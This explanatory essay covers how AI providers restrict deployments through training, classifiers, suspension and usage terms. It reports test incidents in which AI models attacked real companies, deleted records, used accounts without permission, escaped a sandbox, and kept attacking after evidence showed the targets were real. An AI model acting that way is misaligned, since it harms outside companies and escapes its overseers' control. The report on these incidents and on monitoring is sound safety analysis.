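### How a provider can intervene

Providers can train a model to refuse some requests, or to stop and ask. This training stays with the model in every product, including installed copies, although a customer who holds the weights can train it away. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It may still ask at the wrong moments. In 12% of the stops that Anthropic classified, Claude was asking for missing credentials, tokens or access, so a pause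 meant to keep a person in charge can end with the model having more access. Training also can't supply facts the model lacks. The assistant's job is to pay invoices, and a well-forged invoice may give it no reason to refuse.

Classifiers are separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out. A provider can change them without retraining the model, and can use them to block a response before the customer receives it. They are most useful when the text itself is dangerous, as with instructions for making a weapon. They are less useful against fraud, because a request to pay €4,800 reads much the same whether the invoice is real or forged. Classifiers can also block legitimate work. Several of the riskiest groups of calls in Anthropic's study appeared to be security tests, and a classifier that blocked all those calls would hinder people trying to protect their own systems.

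A provider can also check who its customers are before it grants access. OpenAI has a special access programme for life-science researchers who need a less restricted service, and it usually negotiates custom contracts with large partners. Such a check covers the company that signs the contract, but not necessarily the people who later use its product, and it can go out of date when the company changes owners.

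Rate limits restrict how many requests a customer can send in a given period. They slow down an attacker who needs thousands of attempts to find a wording that gets past the classifiers, but they may not prevent fraud with a forged invoice, which can succeed with a single payment.

The provider can suspend a user or a customer, which stops the model's output to them. The contract determines when it may do this. If the software firm sends no user identifiers, the provider can't suspend one client alone. It has to suspend the firm, which cuts off all the firm's clients, including those in the middle of month-end payments, and this gives the provider a reason to hesitate. Suspension can't reverse a payment, and the software firm can connect the wholesaler's payment tool to another provider's model.

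If the model itself is faulty, the provider can retire that version for everyone. It can also close an entire service, as OpenAI did with its Videos API on 24 September 2026. But retiring a version to stop one dangerous deployment would take it away from thousands of harmless ones, and customers with an installed copy could keep using it.

### OpenAI and Cursor

A planned withdrawal can be slow, as OpenAI's dispute with Cursor's owner shows. SpaceX, which also owns the competing Grok models, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. Until then, OpenAI would not supply Cursor with any new models, including the forthcoming Astra.

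OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken contracts with it. Commercial rivalry is another obvious possible motive, but OpenAI did not give it as a reason. OpenAI praised Cursor's team and did not complain about what the models could reach inside the editor.

The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days, so that developers could keep their access for as long as possible. It might act much faster against a customer it caught committing fraud. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that, even after the shutoff, developers could have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by supplying their own API keys and paying standard prices. The model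 could then have had the same access to the same files, with its use billed to a different account.

OpenAI never carried out the shutoff. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. The agreement keeps OpenAI's models in the product, adds Astra, and includes stronger protections for the use of the models and their outputs. The companies have not published the details of these protections, so outsiders can't tell whether they limit what agents can reach or cover something else, such as the use of OpenAI's outputs to train other models.

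OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind. Clubic repeats TechCrunch's suggestion that OpenAI didn't want to lose a popular coding tool while trying to increase revenue before a stock-market listing. Nobody has confirmed this, but any provider has some financial reason to avoid cutting off a large customer. A small software firm would have less influence over the decision. The EU's rules on switching between cloud services might not help it either, since they protect customers that want to leave a provider, not those the provider has dropped, as The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out.

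## What has gone wrong when others set the model's access?

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real businesses during safety tests. All four companies had hired Irregular, a firm that builds simulated computer networks for testing models. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies inside those networks, but some of the networks were connected to the internet.

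The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden piece of information. Because the aim is to measure what the model can do, the provider usually switches off the safeguards that would stop it from attacking anything. Safety then depends mostly on isolation, since a model can't harm an outside company without a connection to it. The test network was supposed to have no outside connection, but it did, so the opportunity-based assurance rested on a false premise.

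### Who left the connection open?

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) says that Irregular supplied the test environment and Anthropic wrote the prompt, which told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The machines were in fact online. Anthropic attributes the mismatch to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and says neither company knew about the internet access.

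Meta blamed Irregular more directly, saying in a statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given Meta's model internet access (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Irregular replied that this was the same fault Anthropic had already disclosed.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that internet access was "unintentionally made available". But it also argues that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers have it, and promises to agree each test's set-up with customers more clearly. That left some doubt about whether someone had connected the network on purpose without telling the customer. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg in November that nobody had configured the isolation controls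 for these tests, and he mentioned time pressure. This account is second-hand, but it fits Irregular's statement that it runs thousands of simulations, usually within 48 to 72 hours.

Irregular made a second mistake in one of the tests. Its engineers invented a name for the target company and checked whether any real company used it, but missed a little-known website that did. In a handful of runs, models attacked the real site. But the name doesn't explain every incident. In two of the three that Anthropic first reported, Claude reached outsiders whose names had nothing to do with the target's. Sealing the network would have made the wrong name harmless, while models could still have reached outsiders if Irregular had only chosen a better name.

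### What the models did to outside companies

Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious damage described in Anthropic's July report. It attacked the same real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

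In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which the July report had not mentioned.

The other companies have published less. OpenAI (2026) says one of its models exploited a real website that it mistook for part of the test. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 accessed information and changed a website's database, according to EconoTimes. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google confirmed Gemini had entered three companies' systems, but said it caused no damage and stopped after determining that they were real.

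### How the gap came to light

None of the four providers is known to have noticed the open connection while its tests were running. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed a different failure, in which its models had escaped from one of its test environments and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That disclosure led Anthropic to start searching its own test records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests that day and found three incidents the next day.

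| Company | When the known incidents took place | How the company found out | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026, and from April | It searched its own records from 23 July | It published reports in July and September |
| OpenAI | Not published | Irregular told it on 29 July | It published a statement on 4 August |
| Meta | Early July | Irregular told it | The Information reported the incident on 5 August, and Meta confirmed it that day |
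| Google | May | Irregular told it at the end of July, by one account | The Wall Street Journal reported the incidents, and Google confirmed them on 18 September |

The entry for Google is based on Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports only that Google detected the incidents in July. Both accounts could be true if Google began looking before Irregular called it.

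Anthropic could see much more of these tests than it can of a customer's product. Its records contained the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. But Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of these records after the tests finished, so the April incident went unnoticed for about three months. The January incident went unnoticed for even longer. Anthropic's first search, which covered 141,006 test runs, relied on an AI agent and missed a set of records that also showed internet access. Anthropic found that set in August, while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and is now investigating the incidents independently.

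It then widened the search to about 481 million records. Software scanned them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

By the time of its July report, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three affected companies, and neither had detected the intrusion.

### What the companies changed

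Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) admits that the company had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access from the test network by default and to verify the block before every evaluation. Testers should also confirm that the task has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target may look for another one. A monitor should watch each run and end it if the model goes outside the permitted area.

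One of the new practices is for testers to write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt rather than "You do not have internet access". If someone has left the connection open, the first sentence still works as an instruction, but the second is false and may lead the model to treat real websites as part of the simulation.

Anthropic also built a classifier to detect attempts to leave a test environment. It blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the old incidents, the ones that block actions live caught the behaviour reliably. A different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on that reasoning and wrongly concluded, as the model had, that the environment was simulated.

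Irregular says it has disabled the affected test, notified the companies concerned and expanded its manual reviews. It also plans to recheck fictional names before each run. Google said it had worked with its testing partner to adjust the procedures, and OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on internet access and reduced safeguards with outside testers. Meta promised a full retrospective. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked how Meta decides when to weaken a model's safeguards for a test. Meta's first statement had not addressed this, and Irregular's misconfiguration explains only the internet connection.

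### Was the set-up or the model at fault?

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, because Claude had written that it believed the real systems were simulated. It withdrew that claim in September, after its researchers had restarted the models at various points in the recorded runs and changed the evidence about whether the environment was real. Mythos 5 continued to attack even when the changes made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model, which had stopped on its own according to the July account, carried on in most of the reruns.

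Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Better instructions might therefore have helped with Opus 4.7 but would have been weak protection against Mythos 5.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in its models, but it still believes that none of them would have happened if the networks had been isolated as intended. The open connection would have been a minor fault if the models had reliably stopped at the first sign of a real company. Because they didn't, preventing the incidents depended heavily on the isolation.

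### How far does this apply to paying customers?

The Irregular tests are an unusually clear example of an access assumption failing because of someone else's set-up. Anthropic had written the assumption in its prompt, but another company controlled whether it was true. As with the invoice assistant, no test of the model alone would have revealed the problem. Four providers had the same problem because they used the same supplier.

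A paying customer who makes the same mistake is less likely to cause this kind of damage. Most customers don't instruct a model to attack anything, and Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Customers also normally get the model with its safeguards on. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But those classifiers only cover cyberattacks, so they would do little for the wholesaler with its forged invoice.

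But a customer's mistake would be harder for the provider to find. Anthropic could search its test records for signs of the internet because it knew the model was not supposed to have access. Customers usually don't tell Anthropic what the model is supposed to reach, so it can't check their traffic in the same way, and under zero data retention its staff might have no records to search. Anthropic could also pause its outside cyber tests until a limited number of testers accepted new conditions. Doing the same to thousands of integrators would shut down their products.

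Anthropic's new practices don't apply to customers who use models with safeguards. But Anthropic is preparing similar practices for the partners that have access to Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards. Those partners' situation is much closer to Irregular's.

### Four ways an assumption about access fails

*Nobody checks the isolation.* This happened in the Irregular tests. Each side could have tried to open an outside web page from the test machines before starting, and Anthropic lists a check of all internet connections among the measures that might have prevented the incidents. The same would happen with the invoice assistant if a software firm told the model provider that the assistant couldn't make payments, but had never tried a payment from the wholesaler's service account.

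*The permission is broader than the task.* In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave models internet access during a cyber test so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the models were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but didn't specify how they could use the internet. The institute found 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used outside accounts and services without permission. Anthropic has said that Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in the institute's testing.

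Here the institute knew that the connection existed but had assumed that the models would use it only for the intended purpose. Three days after the test began, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Allowing downloads only from a list of approved sites would have narrowed the models' access, though it would perhaps have made the test less realistic. The clerk's old access to the payroll folder is the same kind of problem.

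*No one has to approve the action.* Claude Mythos 5 could publish software publicly without a person's approval. The wholesaler had an approval step for every payment until its finance manager switched it off. The four incidents at Anthropic came from runs with about 10 to 34 hours of active work each, and Irregular runs thousands of simulations at a time, so nobody could have approved every step. A person could still approve a few kinds of action, such as publishing software or opening an account with an outside service. Anthropic's new classifier does part of this job automatically.

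*The access arrives later.* Irregular warns that somebody may register a website under a name that a test already uses. The test would then have a real target even though nobody had edited it. This may not be what happened in 2026. Irregular also says its first review missed the connection with the real site, which suggests that the site already existed. The hypothetical bank that adds a payment tool to its MCP server is a plainer example. A check on launch day would find nothing wrong in either case.

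One incident can involve several of these failures. In the Mythos 5 incident, nobody had checked the isolation, and the publication did not require approval. It matters which failures were present because their remedies differ. Requiring approval for each publication would have stopped that incident even with the connection open, but it would not have stopped the other intrusions.

The escape that led to the Hugging Face attack doesn't fit any of the four types. ComplexDiscovery classifies it as a failure of containment rather than configuration, because the environment gave the models no direct internet access and they exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out. Checking the settings would not have revealed that flaw. The relevant question was what further access the models could obtain for themselves. Sharkey and colleagues include such access in a system's reachable capabilities.

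### Why the reports give no failure rate

Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search led to an intrusion, or about one in 23,500, and Irregular reports incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. These figures don't show how likely a model with an open connection is to misuse it, because neither company has published how many of the runs actually had one. The models were also under instructions to break into something, so the figures can't be applied to an assistant that pays invoices.

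It isn't clear how many incidents there were. Irregular says the companies' disclosures concern "the same underlying issue" and are "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, disagrees in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, arguing that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. He is right if the purpose is to count the harm. But adding up the companies' reports doesn't give a reliable total of victims, because models from different providers attacked the same real website.

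Public databases have similar problems. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that has at least two entries for the Meta case. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) covers the intrusion, and OECD's *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach* (2026) combines it with an unrelated court ruling about children's mental health. Someone who counted entries would count the intrusion at least twice and might classify one of those entries as a child safety incident.

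The cases that become public are also not typical. Anthropic looked for its incidents after a competitor's embarrassing disclosure. Google disclosed nothing until a newspaper had the story, and Qazinform reports that Google considered disclosure unnecessary because the model had stopped. In a letter from the Office of Representative Casar, members of Congress who had asked Anthropic for more information complained that the company had withheld some of it. Famous companies and dramatic break-ins attract this attention, but a wholesaler that loses €4,800 to a forged invoice probably won't. Its bank may record the loss as ordinary fraud, without noting that an AI model sent the money.

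## What do acceptable-use terms achieve?

Acceptable-use terms are the contract terms and policies that set out what a model provider's customers may and may not do with its model. A provider that can't see whether the wholesaler's clerk still approves transfers can at least use them to make the software firm promise that somebody does. In the early years of its API, OpenAI went further and reviewed customers' applications before they went live.

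### How OpenAI stopped reviewing applications

When OpenAI opened its API in 2020, every application had to pass a "production review". Reviewers asked who would use the application, how risky it was and what the developer planned to do about misuse. They also asked how open-ended it was, because OpenAI thought a product that wrote large amounts of text in response to any prompt would be especially easy to misuse. OpenAI suggested ways to make a product safer, such as keeping a person involved, restricting who could use it and limiting its topics.

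According to Packt's *Going live*, part of a book about GPT-3, developers needed OpenAI's approval before an application showed the model's output to more than five people, including the developer's own colleagues. A developer who passed that limit without approval could lose access immediately, and perhaps permanently. To get approval, the developer filled in a form about the application's users and safeguards. OpenAI also wanted a video of the application, at most two minutes per feature, in which somebody typed in at least one irrelevant or inappropriate request. It usually replied within two working days.

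This process gave OpenAI information about the product around the model, which API traffic often lacks. But reviewers saw the design only as it stood at the time of review, and the five-person threshold was based on the number of users, not the damage the product could do. If only four clerks had used the invoice assistant, it would not have counted as live, even with a tool for sending payments. This mattered less in 2020, when the API took in and returned text, and the misuses OpenAI singled out were mostly harmful writing such as spam.

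OpenAI dropped its requirement for pre-launch review in stages. In November 2021 it removed the waiting list, so any developer in a supported country could sign up, but it said it still reviewed applications before they went live (OpenAI, 2021). According to the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026), from 25 October 2022 developers had to submit their application but no longer had to wait for approval, and from 9 November 2022 they didn't have to register it at all.

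OpenAI told the wider public about the change on 1 March 2023 in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, which listed the end of pre-launch review among several improvements for developers and attributed it to better automated monitoring. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI will no longer use customer data to train its models*, a spokesperson said that OpenAI had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps" anyway. OpenAI would now monitor developers' traffic and investigate apps that looked problematic.

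A high approval rate is weak evidence that the review was unnecessary. Developers knew what OpenAI would ask and may have added safeguards to pass, and the few applications it rejected may have been the harmful ones. Still, reviewing each new product would have delayed a lot of harmless work. TechCrunch also pointed to a commercial motive, since automated checks would let OpenAI take on more customers when it was under pressure to make a profit.

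Under the policy that took effect on 20 November 2026, OpenAI again requires prior approval for national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses, and for platforms that give third parties direct access to its models. A company that uses the models only to power its own application is exempt. A reseller such as OpenRouter therefore seems to need approval, while the software firm that gives the invoice assistant a payment tool does not.

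### What the providers ban

The current policies of OpenAI and Anthropic both begin with uses they forbid to nearly everyone. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more detailed. Its current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an entry on ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms.

OpenAI and Anthropic both ban weapons work. OpenAI covers the development, procurement and use of weapons in a single line. Anthropic also names software for targeting and fire control, ordinary hardware converted to deliver lethal force, and the mounting of weapons on drones or vehicles. These bans are meant to keep models away from weapons hardware. The provider might easily notice a breach if the developer's standing instructions mentioned a gun. But a developer could call the tool "aim_camera", and the provider would then see only pictures going in and coordinates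 coming out. It would probably learn of the breach from a witness, a video or an injured person.

Most of the other bans concern a purpose or a result. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit fraud, but neither prohibits connecting a model to a bank account. Anthropic states that its policy does not exclude any industry or line of business as such. If the wholesaler's assistant pays a forged invoice, the wholesaler is the victim and hasn't broken the ban on fraud. The fraudster may not be a customer of the model provider.

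The bans in acceptable-use terms can give only limited support to a safety assurance that rests on a model's lack of opportunity. Even if every customer obeyed every ban, thousands of products could still have permission to move money, read personnel files or operate machines.

A few bans do exclude a whole class of product. The 2025 edition of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbids customers to use the API in anything aimed at or likely to attract people under 18. A company that built Gemini into a talking toy would break this rule even if the toy behaved perfectly. OpenAI instead prohibits exposing minors to certain content, such as graphic violence or dangerous challenges, and Anthropic sets additional conditions for products that serve minors. Under those terms, whether a toy maker complied would depend on how the toy behaved.

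A provider has a reasonable chance of noticing a breach of Google's rule from the text it receives, because the standing instructions for a toy would probably mention children, and the users would talk like children. To enforce the rule, the provider mostly needs to check that text.

### Conditions on high-stakes uses

For some uses, the providers ask for human review instead of banning them. This part of the terms comes closest to the wholesaler's problem, because it concerns the level of oversight, which is one of a deployment's affordances.

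OpenAI prohibits customers from automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The ban covers transactions and lists financial activities among the sensitive areas, but it applies only if the action materially affects somebody's rights, safety, access to essential services or other consequential interests. It is debatable whether a €4,800 payment to a cardboard supplier meets that test. The case would be stronger if the supplier were a sole trader waiting for the money.

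Anthropic defines its high-risk areas more narrowly. It lists eleven, including medicine, credit, housing, employment and the law. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the model's recommendation before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it, and must have the authority to change it. The individual concerned must also be told that the customer used AI. The finance rules cover investment and tax advice to individuals but don't mention paying invoices. Anthropic also exempts business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific individual. So the wholesaler probably stayed within Anthropic's rules when the finance manager switched off the clerk's approval.

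Anthropic also waives the review for some decisions that wholly favour the individual, where the law allows it. An insurer may let Claude approve and pay a claim without anyone checking it, but may not let Claude reject one unchecked. This makes sense as protection for honest claimants, who get their money sooner, but it would also let a fraudster be paid for a forged claim before anyone had read it. The review requirement protects individuals from bad decisions, and was not designed to limit how much of a company's money a model can reach.

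The table applies the two policies to four products. The entries are interpretations of the published texts, since neither company has ruled on these examples.

| Product | Under OpenAI's policy | Under Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice assistant sends payments that nobody approves | Unclear: it depends on whether a payment materially affects a person | Probably allowed |
| A recruitment program rejects job applicants without anyone checking | A breach, because employment is a listed area | A breach, because a qualified person must review the recommendation first |
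| A robotic arm stacks boxes next to warehouse staff, and nobody approves each movement | Unclear: the policy covers actions that affect safety, but its list of areas doesn't mention warehouse machinery | Allowed if a qualified person can stop the arm and its safety limits don't depend on the model |
| A gun aims itself with the help of camera images | A breach, unless OpenAI has granted an exception | A breach, unless a government contract allows it |

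A provider would have trouble detecting the breach in the second row. It could see that the model was ranking applicants but not whether anyone reviewed the result later, as in Anthropic's traffic study. A rejected applicant is better placed to discover the problem, but may not know that the company used AI if the company also ignored the disclosure rule.

The conditions also change over time. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* explained that the high-risk requirements applied only to outputs shown to consumers, not to dealings between businesses. The current policy applies them to anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation. A firm that sold recruitment software to other businesses in 2025 may not have had to arrange human review then, but could now be in breach without having changed the software.

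### Machines that can hurt people

Anthropic has separate rules for hardware that acts on a model's output without human approval. They cover equipment that moves through shared space, applies dangerous force, controls hazardous energy or materials, acts on the human body, operates safety systems or runs industrial processes. Examples include a drone in a public park and a valve that releases a toxic chemical. A household device is exempt if its built-in limits prevent anything worse than discomfort.

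The customer must have a qualified person who can watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or stay in a safe state when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Anthropic. Limits on such things as speed, force, temperature or dose must come from the equipment itself or from a controller that works independently of the model's output.

The integrator might set a maximum speed in the warehouse arm's controller. The model could still request a faster movement, by mistake or because an attacker had planted an instruction, but the controller would not carry it out. This limit restricts the affordance directly, since the model stays connected to the arm but can do less with it.

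Anthropic can't confirm from its servers that the limit exists, so without an on-site inspection the first sign of a breach may be an accident. A safety inspector in the warehouse could test the arm in a few minutes.

### Who answers for an agent's actions?

Anthropic makes customers responsible for ensuring that their agents follow the policy, including when they act through tools, browsers and connected systems. The clause leaves customers free to choose the tools. If the invoice assistant came across a supplier's password and used it to look up an order, the wholesaler could be in breach even though nobody there had asked it to do this.

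Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) gives examples of actions that an agent may not take without authorisation, such as installing monitoring software or using another person's stored credentials to get into their account. The second example is meant to limit access that an agent comes across during a task, such as through a browser still logged in to somebody's bank.

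The word "authorisation" leaves some cases open. If the assistant can open the payroll folder only because the clerk once worked in personnel, it has technical permission to read the salaries, and arguably the company's consent too. The provider might see a list of salaries in the traffic, but it wouldn't know that the clerk had changed jobs.

OpenAI also has rules for its own ChatGPT agent. *Using Operator in line with our policies* forbids users from concealing AI's role in a task or using the agent for regulated activities without following the applicable laws. OpenAI can enforce these rules inside its own product, but an integrator that builds a similar agent through the API has to supply its own controls.

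Such a rule can make an integrator more careful, because the integrator would lose its access if the rule were broken. It is much less useful against an agent that does something its owner did not want or expect. Several models attacked real companies during the Irregular tests although nobody involved had meant them to, and a clause about responsibility would not have closed the open connection.

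### How the rules reach the clerk

The provider's contract is with its customer, but the person who misuses the product may be someone who gets access through that customer. Anthropic addresses this by applying its policy to everyone who submits inputs, including people who use Claude through another company's product, a cloud platform or an authorised reseller. Its *Commercial Terms* allow the customer "and its Users" to use the service only if they comply with that policy.

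OpenAI makes the integrator responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what end users do through its application. The integrator must also not allow end users to break OpenAI's rules. If the clerk used the invoice assistant to write threatening letters, OpenAI could hold the software firm responsible.

Neither arrangement ensures that the clerk knows the rules, but for some services the providers require the customer to pass on specific information. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require companies that buy Claude for their staff on a Team or Enterprise plan to tell those staff that the Usage Policy applies. OpenAI's *Service Terms* set a stricter duty for a feature that creates synthetic voices from a written description. The customer must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, leave the signs of its origin in place, and require its end users to do the same.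 This duty is unusually easy to verify, because an outsider could check it by using the product and reading its terms.

The duty is harder to meet when the chain is longer. If a consultancy installs the invoice assistant on a workflow platform, each company has to pass the rules to the next, and if one standard contract omits them, the wholesaler may not learn of them. Google once had a rule that would have kept such chains short. The May 2024 edition of its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* required customers to use the API directly or in a service they offered directly to end users, and not to power another API. This would have prevented customers from reselling Gemini to developers Google didn't know, but it would also have excluded platforms that many small firms depend on.

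### Checking compliance

Monitoring has replaced much of what OpenAI's reviewers used to do. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes how automated systems scan use of the Gemini API for hate speech, harassment, sexual material and dangerous content, and how people then check projects that repeatedly look suspicious. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* describes a similar process for cloud customers, based on a section of the contract about AI safety and abuse.

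These systems suit rules about content. To audit access, the provider would have to ask the software firm and the wholesaler for other evidence: the assistant's permissions at the bank, the settings of the approval step, or the results of a test in which somebody tries to make a payment that should fail.

On a cloud platform, the model provider may not even receive customers' prompts or the model's answers. Under Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers using Claude on Google's cloud, Anthropic received usage data, such as the volume of use, to check compliance with its policy, but not that text. A sudden jump in volume might point to a spam operation, but an assistant that pays one forged invoice among hundreds of real ones would look normal.

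Providers therefore depend on other people to report problems. Anthropic gives an email address for reporting harmful outputs, and OpenAI offers a way to report misuse. Yet both companies restrict the tests that would produce some of the most useful reports. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards, and Anthropic requires authorisation before anyone tries to get round its products' safeguards.

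The companies have some reason for these restrictions, since an attacker can claim to be a tester. But a consumer group that buys a talking toy and tries to provoke it into saying something dangerous can examine the finished product, including the integrator's own filters, which the model provider usually can't do. Allowing good-faith tests of products on public sale would help providers find breaches that their monitoring misses.

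### Suspension

A provider can act without proof of a violation. If Anthropic suspects one, it may warn the customer or slow, suspend or end the customer's access. OpenAI may withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, and it allows appeals. Anthropic also forbids customers from giving access to anyone it has banned, so a software firm that let a banned company use its account would risk losing its own access.

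ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic's contract lets it suspend a customer if it reasonably believes a violation has occurred, without liability for the customer's lost profits or data. This removes one reason for Anthropic to hesitate, the fear that a customer suspended by mistake will sue. It also shifts the risk of loss from a mistaken suspension to the software firm and its clients.

Suspension can create a danger when the model controls a machine. If a provider cuts off a customer while its drone is in the air, somebody has to be able to land it. Anthropic's rule that equipment must reach a safe state when it loses its connection makes suspension safer, but only if the customer has followed it. The customers a provider most wants to suspend may be the least likely to have done so.

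### Are the terms legally enforceable?

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) compares the policies of 30 developers and distinguishes them from model cards, which describe a model and often list uses it isn't meant for. Model cards aren't legally binding. A developer that puts a restriction in its contract is trying to give the restriction more force than a recommendation has.

Suing a customer over a breach would still be difficult. If OpenAI sued the software firm because the invoice assistant made payments without human review, it would have to prove what happened inside the wholesaler's systems. It might also struggle to show a loss of its own, since the missing €4,800 belonged to the wholesaler. The wholesaler would usually be unable to sue under a contract between two other companies. It would also be hard to argue that the clerk had agreed to the policy if the clerk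 never accepted or even saw it.

In practice, a provider seldom needs a court judgment to enforce its terms. It runs the servers, so it can suspend a customer first and leave the customer to challenge the decision. The terms give the provider a ground for suspension that both sides accepted in advance. Without them, suspending a customer could breach the provider's own promise to supply the service.

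Written terms also put the customer on notice. An integrator that has agreed to fit independent safety limits can't easily claim after an accident that nobody told it they were necessary. A ban can also affect how a system is classified under the EU's AI Act, because classification depends partly on the system's intended purpose. These are reasons to think that terms affect who bears the blame and who keeps access, but a claim that the model *will not* cause a harm needs evidence that customers keep their promises.

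### When the customer refuses the limits

A powerful customer can try to change a provider's terms instead of accepting them. On 27 February 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that the Pentagon had identified Anthropic's refusal to remove its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons as a supply-chain concern. The entry refers to a US law that lets the Defense Department treat a supplier as a supply-chain risk. According to the entry, federal officials may face restrictions or closer scrutiny when they buy Anthropic's products for military and other government use. ConductAtlas compiled the entry from public reports, so it is a second-hand account.

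Anthropic's standard terms are hard to reconcile with many military uses. They forbid using its products for weapons, for targeting, and for battlefield management that involves tracking people without their consent. Government buyers are not automatically exempt. Anthropic's July 2025 terms for customers buying through Carahsoft, a public-sector reseller, required them to follow the Usage Policy, even though other clauses made allowances for US federal bodies.

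Anthropic's policy allows it to agree different restrictions with a government customer, to suit the customer's public mission and legal powers, if Anthropic judges the contract and safeguards adequate. OpenAI requires prior approval for national security work and may grant exceptions to particular partners. It still expects those partners to preserve human judgement over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and to respect its prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance.

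A defence ministry has a serious argument against such limits. Laws and courts already restrict what it may do, and voters can remove the government that directs it but not the model provider. It also can't plan an operation around software that a company might withdraw if it suspects a breach of its terms. On this view, a supplier's private judgement about what force is permissible is a risk to the supply chain.

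The provider can answer that a use may be lawful and still be unsafe. The provider has tested the model and may know that the model mistakes one kind of vehicle for another too often to be used for choosing targets. The law of armed conflict doesn't set an error rate for a particular model, and legislators may take years to consider setting one. The provider may also be unable to see how the model is used on a military network after delivery, so the contract negotiation could be its last good chance to object.

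Both arguments have merit. A government has the better claim to decide which uses of force are legitimate, but the provider often knows more about what its model can do reliably. A contract could reflect this by tying a restriction to evidence, such as barring the model from selecting targets until it passes a test that both sides accept. The ministry might still reject any condition that lets a supplier interrupt its operations.

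Exceptions for governments also weaken any assurance that a provider bases on its public terms. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists in its policy the customers that have received an exception, so readers can't infer from a ban on weapons use that none of a provider's models is connected to a weapon. The customers with the most dangerous hardware are also among those with the most power to negotiate exceptions.

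### Is a technical limit stronger than a contract?

A provider might avoid some of these difficulties by relying on how it delivers the model. If the model runs only in the provider's cloud, a customer can't install it inside a missile, whatever the contract permits. OpenAI made a general version of this argument in 2020, when it explained why it offered GPT-3 through an API instead of releasing the weights. It said it could change or withdraw access if an application proved harmful, which it couldn't do with a published model.

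OpenAI originally also argued that it could better prevent misuse because it limited the API to approved customers and uses. After it stopped reviewing applications, it could still cut off a harmful product but had lost its main opportunity to refuse one before launch.

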